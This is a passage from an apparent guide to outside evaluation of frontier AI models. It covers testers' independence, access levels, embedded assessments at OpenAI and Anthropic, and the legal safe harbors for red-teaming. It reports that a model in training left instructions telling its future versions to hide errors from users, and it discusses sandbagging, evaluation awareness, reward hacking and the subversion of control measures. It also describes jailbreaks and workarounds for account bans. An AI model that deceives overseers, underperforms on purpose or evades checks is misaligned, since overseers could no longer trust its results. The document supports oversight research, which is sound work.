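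None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Withholding the solutions to 50 problems was a sensible remedy, because a model that did much better on the others would arouse suspicion. But that set wasn't ready when o3's score came out, and by then readers had good reason to wonder what else they hadn't heard. Epoch could easily have disclosed the funding early on.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

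Outside testers also depend on the developer's employees to answer their questions. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissals to outside evaluators.

Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026, carrying NPR's reporting). In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

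Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

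OpenAI disputes their account. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. METR declined to comment to NPR.

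Neither side has published documents that would settle the matter. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief evaluators could break company rules in doing so. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to withdraw from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with Transluce suggests that the company hasn't given up on outside assessment in general, but doesn't show whether it will withdraw from METR.

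Whatever the reasons for the firings, the effect on other employees could be serious. An engineer who doesn't know which remark to an evaluator might get her fired will probably say less. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Testers could ask for the same before they start, because a contract that covers only what the tester may repeat doesn't tell the developer's staff what they may say.

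### Are universities more independent?

A professor with a permanent post and a public grant can test a released model, choose the question and publish without asking anyone's permission. Few invited testers have as much independence. This independence comes from the job, the funding and the absence of a contract, and a professor can lose much of it by agreeing to test an unreleased model. OpenAI's published terms expressly mention academic publication and don't exempt universities from the requirement for written approval.

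Universities also sell assessments. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a paid service for testing medical AI systems, with fees that don't depend on favourable findings. The school fixes its clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before anyone reviews the system's answers, and the company can correct facts but has no control over the ratings. These safeguards would transfer well to red-teaming of frontier models, and commercial firms could adopt them just as easily.

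Industry grants and computing credits could give a university lab the same reasons for caution as METR's free tokens, and perhaps stronger ones. A grant may pay for a doctoral student's entire position, and a supervisor will hesitate to risk that over one paper. This effect is inferred from incentives, not measured, and it would depend on the size of the grant and how easily the lab could replace it.

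People also move between universities and developers. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, headed OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, before the company moved him to work on AI reasoning. Such moves bring academic expertise into companies, and people who return to universities know what to look for. But a doctoral student who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. Non-profits have a similar problem, since Barnes says METR hires people who might otherwise work at AI developers.

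The word "university" on a report indicates who employs the tester, but little about payment, contract terms or the right to publish. A professor under a non-disclosure agreement may be less free to publish than METR now is in its work with Anthropic.

### Questions to ask of a disclosure statement

Most reports on frontier models include a few lines about funding or conflicts of interest. A reader can test them with these questions:

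1. Who paid for the staff, the computing and the access to the model? "No payment" may leave out free tokens.
2. How much of the tester's yearly income comes from this developer, or from others like it?
3. Who chose the questions, and what did the developer rule out?
4. Who had to approve the text, and could they legally block a conclusion as well as a confidential detail?
5. What did the developer ask the tester to remove, and did it matter to the argument?
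6. Which version of the model produced each result, and did the tester have to leave out results from unreleased versions?
7. Who could have stopped the work early, and would the public have heard about it?
8. Do any of the testers own shares in the developer, have close personal ties to its staff, or hope to work there?
9. When did the tester disclose all this, and did the people who contributed to the test know it before they agreed to help?

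If the statement leaves a question open, writing to the tester is worthwhile. Even a reply that the contract forbids disclosure is a partial answer to the fourth question.

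## Access that developers grant to outside testers

The right to publish is of little use to testers who had too little access to reach a conclusion. Fernley can show its research company everything it controls, including the agent's instructions, the code that issues refunds and the logs of past conversations. It can't share the underlying model's weights or training records, because it never had them. Only the model's developer can show those to outsiders, and until recently developers usually offered a few days of sending prompts and reading answers.

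### The model, the information and the time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, model information and time. Model access is what a tester can do with the model itself, from typing requests to retraining it. Model information is what the developer discloses about the model, such as the training data, the results of internal tests and the safeguards in the finished product.

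A tester may have plenty of one kind of access and too little of another. For example, a tester who has the model's weights but no description of the product's filters could find a serious weakness and be unable to say whether it affects the public.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. At AL1, the tester has black-box access and minimal information. This is enough to find jailbreaks and to confirm a dangerous capability that the model shows during the test, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model lacks one. The developer risks relatively little, although a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

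AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information. The tester can see how close a model came to giving a dangerous answer, and can target gaps in the developer's own tests. But the developer has to reveal details of its design and safeguards that a competitor or an attacker would want. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for releases with a significant jump in ability.

At AL3, the tester has white-box access and comprehensive information, and can retrain the model or search its activations for knowledge that its outputs don't show. This probably gives the most accurate picture of risk, but it also creates the greatest danger of theft and tampering. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL3 mainly for step changes in ability and cases where the release decision depends on the result.

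The labels don't specify how long a test lasted, so anyone told that a test took place "at AL2" should still ask. The boundaries between the levels are also unsettled. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's written-out reasoning as black-box, since it is still text, while others count it as grey-box. A contract should therefore list the specific items a tester will get.

Actual arrangements can also fall between levels. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had online access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, METR had black-box access to the model but considerably more than minimal information.

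### Why deeper access finds more dangers

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to each next token. They help testers most with rare behaviour, which sampling can easily miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). If a million people asked the same question, about 100 of them would get the dangerous answer.

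With log-probabilities, the tester can write out the dangerous answer and read off how likely the model was to produce it. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token *t* | question, earlier tokens)

If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. A tester who can see these probabilities can find the answer in one reading, whereas a thousand samples would probably not include it.

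This figure covers only one wording, so the chance of getting the same advice in some form is higher. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester still has to sample many lines of reasoning.

Log-probabilities also make ordinary scores less noisy, the benefit that Charnock and colleagues emphasise. If a model has a 30% chance of picking the right option in a multiple-choice question, a single try gives a score of either zero or one, while reading the probability gives 0.3 directly.

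Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. A model may fail a test because it has learned to refuse or because it is deliberately underperforming. If a few hundred examples are enough to make it perform well, it probably had most of the ability already. The tester should also train a weaker model on the same examples to check whether the examples themselves taught the skill. Fine-tuning also shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them. OpenAI's own retraining of gpt-oss similarly showed what people who downloaded that model could do with it.

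Helpful-only models deal with refusals more directly. For example, the public version of a model might refuse 60 of 100 questions about viruses and get 30 of the rest right, while the helpful-only version gets 75 right. A tester who saw only the public version would report 30% and might conclude that the model knew little. The helpful-only score is a much better estimate of what someone could get after a successful jailbreak. When no helpful-only version is available, raw reasoning can help because it may show whether the model couldn't solve a problem or solved it and withheld the answer.

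Deeper access can also reduce false alarms, because testers can rerun a surprising result and ask how the product differs from the test version. Some of the research that Charnock and colleagues draw on used open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Evidence from closed frontier models is harder to get because developers have seldom given outsiders the access needed to produce it.

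### How long testers get

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days recommended in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The longest period in Charnock and colleagues' classification is more than 20 business days.

A week of access gives testers little time to correct mistakes. If a tester discovers on Wednesday that the harness has been cutting off the model's longer answers, the tester has two working days left to fix it and rerun the tests. With a month, the tester could also design new tests based on the first results.

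The time outsiders got in 2026 varied widely. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 person-days. In November, Apollo announced that it would send six people to OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 person-days. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks, but it starts in early December and runs through the holidays.

Apollo and Transluce are using these longer stays to study how OpenAI trains and checks its models, so the stays do not show that testing before a release has become less rushed. Testers may still have only days to examine a new model before its launch.

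### What developers fear, and the available answers

Developers have reason to be cautious. A thief could get in through a tester's laptop, and even honest testers can reveal too much. For example, Nicholas Carlini and others showed in 2024 that an outsider could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Testers who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

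That last worry came up in negotiations last autumn. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, which relied on unnamed sources, AI companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Applying that bar to individuals seems workable, but applying it to whole organisations would leave companies short of evaluators, because there are so few such organisations and one of them, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

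The most detailed attempt to match risks with safeguards comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Its May 2026 paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), sets out seven categories of security risk: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

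Hurel and colleagues then rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. A developer can use the ratings to set conditions on a particular type of access when it might otherwise refuse the whole request. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign them to the developer, the tester or both. The controls follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

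They also want developers and testers to agree on common names for access levels, develop shared standards for secure access, and update the framework as threats change. Google supported the project, and the ratings reflect workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. The ratings are informed judgements about what could go wrong, not a record of how often outside testers have caused a leak.

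Several technical safeguards would let testers do more without giving them a copy of the model. With structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the tester request particular measurements, such as activations or gradients, through a controlled connection. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer where a tester's program can run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are probably not ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient on large computations and that current enclaves require every party to be online at once.

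Older industries have simpler methods, which would suit documents especially well. A company can have testers read sensitive files in a supervised room, lend them accounts that expire automatically and log everything they open. Non-disclosure agreements and personnel checks add legal protection. Some of these measures have a drawback for readers of the final report, however. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a tester needs to judge a model's risk.

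Outside testing also creates work for the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and the people who know most about a new model are busy finishing it. Appointing one liaison helps, as do standard terms that don't have to be renegotiated each time. METR's questionnaire may have saved some work, since OpenAI could update its earlier answers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

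Developers can reduce delay by letting testers start on earlier versions of a model, as OpenAI says it has done since GPT-4. Testers should then repeat the important tests on the final version, in case late training changed the results. Developers can also separate the assessment from the launch. METR did this in a pilot that covered four developers' most capable internal models, and it plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a release is due.

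Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessment. This argument is weak because companies are volunteering for the limited access they now give, and might still consider deeper access not worthwhile. Charnock and colleagues argue more convincingly that other industries have managed similar risks with similar safeguards.

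### The embedded assessments of late 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside testers work within the developer's organisation and have access to some of its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. A misaligned model could do serious damage while the developer is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the developer's monitors and procedures. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

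Apollo adds that final-version testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A second case supports its argument. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An outsider who only queried the finished product could easily have missed that. Although Apollo stands to gain from more embedded work, both examples are relevant.

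Anthropic's October agreement, which gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, appears to be the most generous so far. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. His objection is persuasive against treating METR's work as a check on the whole company, but has less force against a narrow finding that METR had time to investigate properly.

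OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo's team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For this work, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, the models' reasoning and rewards from training runs, and the ability to query intermediate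 versions of the models.

Transluce will do the smaller job of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task as intended). The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine its training records, intermediate versions of the model and reports from OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

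Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will use its own software to analyse OpenAI's models during training. It may well have the deepest view of the models themselves, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this seems a lot like contract work. He is probably right, even though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

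Apollo and Transluce have described their conditions in the most detail. The table also draws on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which criticises the terms.

| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to a handful of models |
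| Contact with staff | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones |
| Attestation | Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No such rule in the announced terms |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential material, including evidence, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
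| Disputes | Apollo may say publicly how a redaction or refused attestation limits its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Publication | Two reports, including the questions Apollo couldn't assess | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that one of the monitors was switched off for a weekend. Under the attestation rule, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must find the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and may also protect the engineer, but it leaves Apollo dependent on the company for facts that were never written down.

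Transluce's pilot includes at least one internal-only model, and the ban on publishing results about such models could keep the most worrying findings from the public. If that model tried to deceive its testers, the Safety and Security Committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not find out. However, Transluce will publish a list of what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every outside tester should ask for the right to publish such a list, since it reveals no trade secrets and shows readers where the gaps in access are.

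### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scope was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In the same report, she pointed out that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

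OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process to get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

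This is a fair defence of the pilots as a first step, but it doesn't show that they fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the November agreements to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He still welcomes the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them.

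The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, notes that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

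Their factual claims are compatible, because OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is only one part of one model's training. Apollo could learn a lot from that run about whether it rewarded subversion, but much less about other models or about what happened when OpenAI's staff used a model.

OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the first stage of Apollo's assessment was to cover "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The announcement expressly limited METR's first assessment to a single run but set no such limit for Apollo's. The word "selected" gives OpenAI some discretion, and the first stage may be starting with one model. Even so, a reader in November would reasonably have expected it to cover more than one part of one model's training.

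According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. Apollo's terms allow it to do so, and the result would be honest, though disappointing to anyone hoping for reassurance. It would be worse if Apollo found no subversion in one training run and people then quoted that as a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

### What a university lab can get

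None of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have named for embedded work is a university. The pilots' terms suggest why a university lab would struggle to take part. Few professors could send six people to San Francisco for four months, and OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce embeds. A doctoral student in Transluce's position couldn't include results from an internal-only model in a public thesis.

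Academics can take part as individuals by joining a non-profit's team for the length of a project. The non-profit would handle the contract and security requirements.

A lab can also work with a developer on a joint study or agree to test an unreleased model from its own offices. This seems the most realistic way to get a helpful-only version, raw reasoning or log-probabilities, because the developer can supply all three through a controlled connection without handing over the weights. The lab should ask the developer to keep the same version available after the test so that another group can repeat the work. It will have more trouble getting training records or conversations with staff, which are the main advantages of embedding.

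Outside testers can instead test models without the developer's help. The three such evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that release weights for anyone to download. A university lab with enough computing power can have white-box access to these models for as long as it likes, but its findings may not hold for closed models.

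## Testing released models without the developer's agreement

Most academics test models without an invitation, as METR did with the Chinese models, and are limited to the access the public can get. They can open an ordinary account, apply to a researcher programme (in which a developer gives selected applicants free credits or extra access), look for flaws under a bug bounty, or download an open-weight model.

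| Route | What a tester can examine | Who can stop the work | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | The finished product with its filters, through prompts and answers | The developer, by suspending the account | Generally free, but the developer may react by closing the account |
| Researcher programme | Whatever the developer approves | The developer, by rejecting or ignoring the application | Depends on the programme's terms |
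| Bug bounty | Only the systems and kinds of flaw that the developer lists | The developer, by ruling a test out of scope | Usually after a waiting period |
| Open-weight model | The whole model, including gradients and activations | Hardly anyone in practice | Free, within the licence and the law |

Of these routes, only a public account is open to everyone and lets a red team test the product as customers use it. Red teams are also most likely to break the rules when using this route.

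### Terms of service and the anti-hacking laws

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which forbid some uses. A red team has to make forbidden requests to find out whether the model refuses them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of the research that had exposed jailbreaks and similar flaws. A developer could close the account of a researcher who broke the terms, or sue.

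Suspension is probably the more common of the two. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in prepaid subscriptions and end unrelated projects that depend on the same account.

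Two US laws are relevant to this testing but hard to apply to it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access it allowed. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues concede that applying the first law to hostile prompts is complicated, but they argue that researchers face a real legal risk. They cite earlier cases against security researchers and OpenAI's claim, in response to a lawsuit from The New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

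The Justice Department announced four years ago that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the federal computer-misuse law, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover every kind of red teaming. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic output are not necessarily "security" work. Generating some outputs, particularly certain images, can be illegal whatever the purpose, and a company can't promise a researcher immunity from criminal law.

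Deployers can run into the same rules. Fernley's research company will attack the customer-service agent through Fernley's own account with the model's developer. Fernley can authorise attacks on its agent, but it can't waive the developer's terms. If the developer mistook the test for abuse and suspended the account, the agent would stop working. Before the test, Fernley should get the developer's written permission or confirm that the current terms allow the test.

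### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and his 22 co-authors asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. The first was a legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. The second was a technical safe harbor, a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to reinstate any account penalised by mistake.

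A researcher needs both a legal and a technical safe harbor. Suppose a doctoral student gets a chatbot to explain how to forge a prescription and reports it to the developer. A legal safe harbor would protect her from a lawsuit, but an automated system might still close her account and end the study. If she had only a technical safe harbor, she could finish the study, but the company could then threaten legal action.

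Researchers would also have to test only the systems that the company had put in scope, avoid harming users, and stop at once if they came across someone else's private data. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company could no longer decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, which gave researchers little protection in a dispute.

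Longpre and colleagues also described how fear of reprisal affected research. Some people delayed projects or chose milder subjects, such as text when images would have been more revealing. Others shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes. These observations came from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which left out anyone the risks had deterred altogether. The reported problems are believable, but we can't tell from them how much research never happened.

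The campaign had an early success. Some of the co-authors say in a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor, which had covered security research, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The safe harbor's scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Cohere, a smaller developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks on its service but made no explicit legal promise. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the case to US policymakers, arguing that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

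### What the Copyright Office decided

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can, on the advice of the Copyright Office, exempt particular uses from section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, campaigners asked for an exemption for AI research. Longpre and Klyman met officials in August 2024 alongside an advocacy group and argued that the exemption should cover all good-faith research into trustworthiness, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

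They lost, largely for reasons that help red-teamers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, explained that section 1201 protects a measure that normally requires some information or process to get past it, as a login page requires a password. She then considered the methods that researchers had described:

- **New accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the matter don't count this as breaking a lock.
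- **Rate limits.** These cap the number of requests a user can make in a given time. A script that waits one second after an error, then two, then four is trying to stay within the limit.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** A model's safeguards have no key, since an almost infinite variety of prompts gets through them. The Register saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.
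- **Fine-tuning.** Training that teaches a model to refuse is unlikely to count as a lock, partly because even harmless retraining can weaken it by accident.

Hacking the login system could still break the law. The Register of Copyrights added in a footnote that she was not approving of researchers opening new accounts to get around a ban, only finding that section 1201 doesn't cover it.

She concluded that researchers' difficulties came from the developers' control over their platforms, citing the safe harbor paper's own statement that legal protection doesn't prevent account suspensions. The banned Midjourney user had opened two more accounts and finished his project. In another study, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main jailbreak experiments, partly because repeated failures led to suspensions, but they never said that fear of section 1201 had stopped them from working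 around the suspensions.

Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Library of Congress accepted the Office's recommendation against the exemption. An Office official later said the refusal was not a judgement on the research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the Office's reasoning, because a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over a jailbreak can now quote it in reply. The gain is real but limited, since the reasoning doesn't affect claims under the computer-misuse law or for breach of contract. The Register also admitted that she had only a "thin record" on one method, switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit, so a court with more evidence might disagree.

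The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round, and announced on 28 October in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that it intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, confirms that the renewals include good-faith security research. The Office has also sorted the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Gayed mentions captioning, video games and smart televisions but doesn't list all ten, so the notice itself is the place to check for an AI research exemption. Supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026, and the Office will take replies until 22 March 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

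### Company promises since 2024

Private companies have moved closer to the 2024 proposal than the law has. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. Companies can use its standard wording to authorise good-faith tests of their AI systems and offer testers legal protection. According to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, HackerOne's customers can adopt it alongside the company's older safe harbor for ordinary software.

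In the older document, HackerOne tells both sides in a dispute over good faith to look to common best practices in security research, which is fairer than leaving the decision to the company. It also advises researchers to ask first when they aren't sure whether something is allowed.

The AI framework protects a researcher only when the company that owns the system has adopted it. A company can waive only its own claims, so Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted by MSSP Alert, seems too optimistic in expecting the framework to protect testing firms from much of the liability if something goes wrong. If Fernley adopted the framework, a student who tricked its agent into an improper refund would have Fernley's promise not to sue, but not one from the model's developer or from a customer whose address the agent had revealed. The student should also ask whether their account could be suspended, since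 a promise not to sue doesn't prevent that.

Labs still need to read the developers' terms carefully. OpenAI encourages "responsible vulnerability research and disclosure" and refers hackers to the rules of its bug bounty. An invitation to report security flaws doesn't necessarily cover a study of political bias or dangerous medical advice. Before starting, a lab should save a dated copy of the terms and ask the developer in writing about anything unclear. It should also keep other projects off the account it uses for the test.

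### The case for restrictions

Developers have good reason to forbid these requests. A student researcher who asks how to disable a factory's safety valve sends the same words as a saboteur, and a saboteur who gets caught can claim to be a researcher. Even Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that developers would struggle to tell the two apart without notable costs.

They propose basing protection on what people do with a flaw, so a researcher who reports it and keeps it confidential would be protected, and someone who sells it would not. Malicious users are unlikely to obey the terms anyway, and strict enforcement may discourage honest testers from studying the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

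This argument is persuasive for most flaws. Nobody is much worse off if a student discovers that Fernley's agent gives refunds to anyone who mentions a lawyer, provided the student tells Fernley and keeps no money. The argument is less persuasive when the output itself is dangerous. If a chatbot provides a working recipe for a nerve agent, the developer can close the account the next day but can't take the recipe back. It is reasonable to approve people in advance for such work.

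Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities and non-profits vet researchers, much as the University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Each institution would have its own credentials for the model and would be responsible for any misuse of them. This would make it harder for a developer to favour friendly researchers. But a university responsible for every misuse might be as cautious as the developer, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could still partner with very few institutions.

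### Models with restricted access

Developers now approve some users of their strongest 2026 models in advance, especially for cyber and biology work. The public version refuses sensitive requests in these fields, while approved users get fewer refusals under what developers call "trusted access".

An academic with only a public account can test whether a model's safeguards hold and measure how often they block harmless work, such as a question about patching a server. But the public version is a poor guide to what approved users can do. If a jailbreak produces clumsy attack code, the tester can't tell whether the model is bad at hacking or the jailbreak made it perform worse. A score from the public version also can't show how much damage someone could do with an approved user's stolen account.

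Trusted access may suit companies that defend networks better than it suits academics. A hospital's security team can explain exactly which systems it wants to protect, while a doctoral student who wants to find and publish a new attack has a harder case to make and may have no security department to vouch for her. This is an inference from what each applicant can offer. Developers could easily correct the imbalance by reserving places for academics.

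Before applying, a lab should ask which people and requests the approval would cover, whether it could publish failures as well as successes, and whether another lab could get the same version. The last question also applies to tests before release.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

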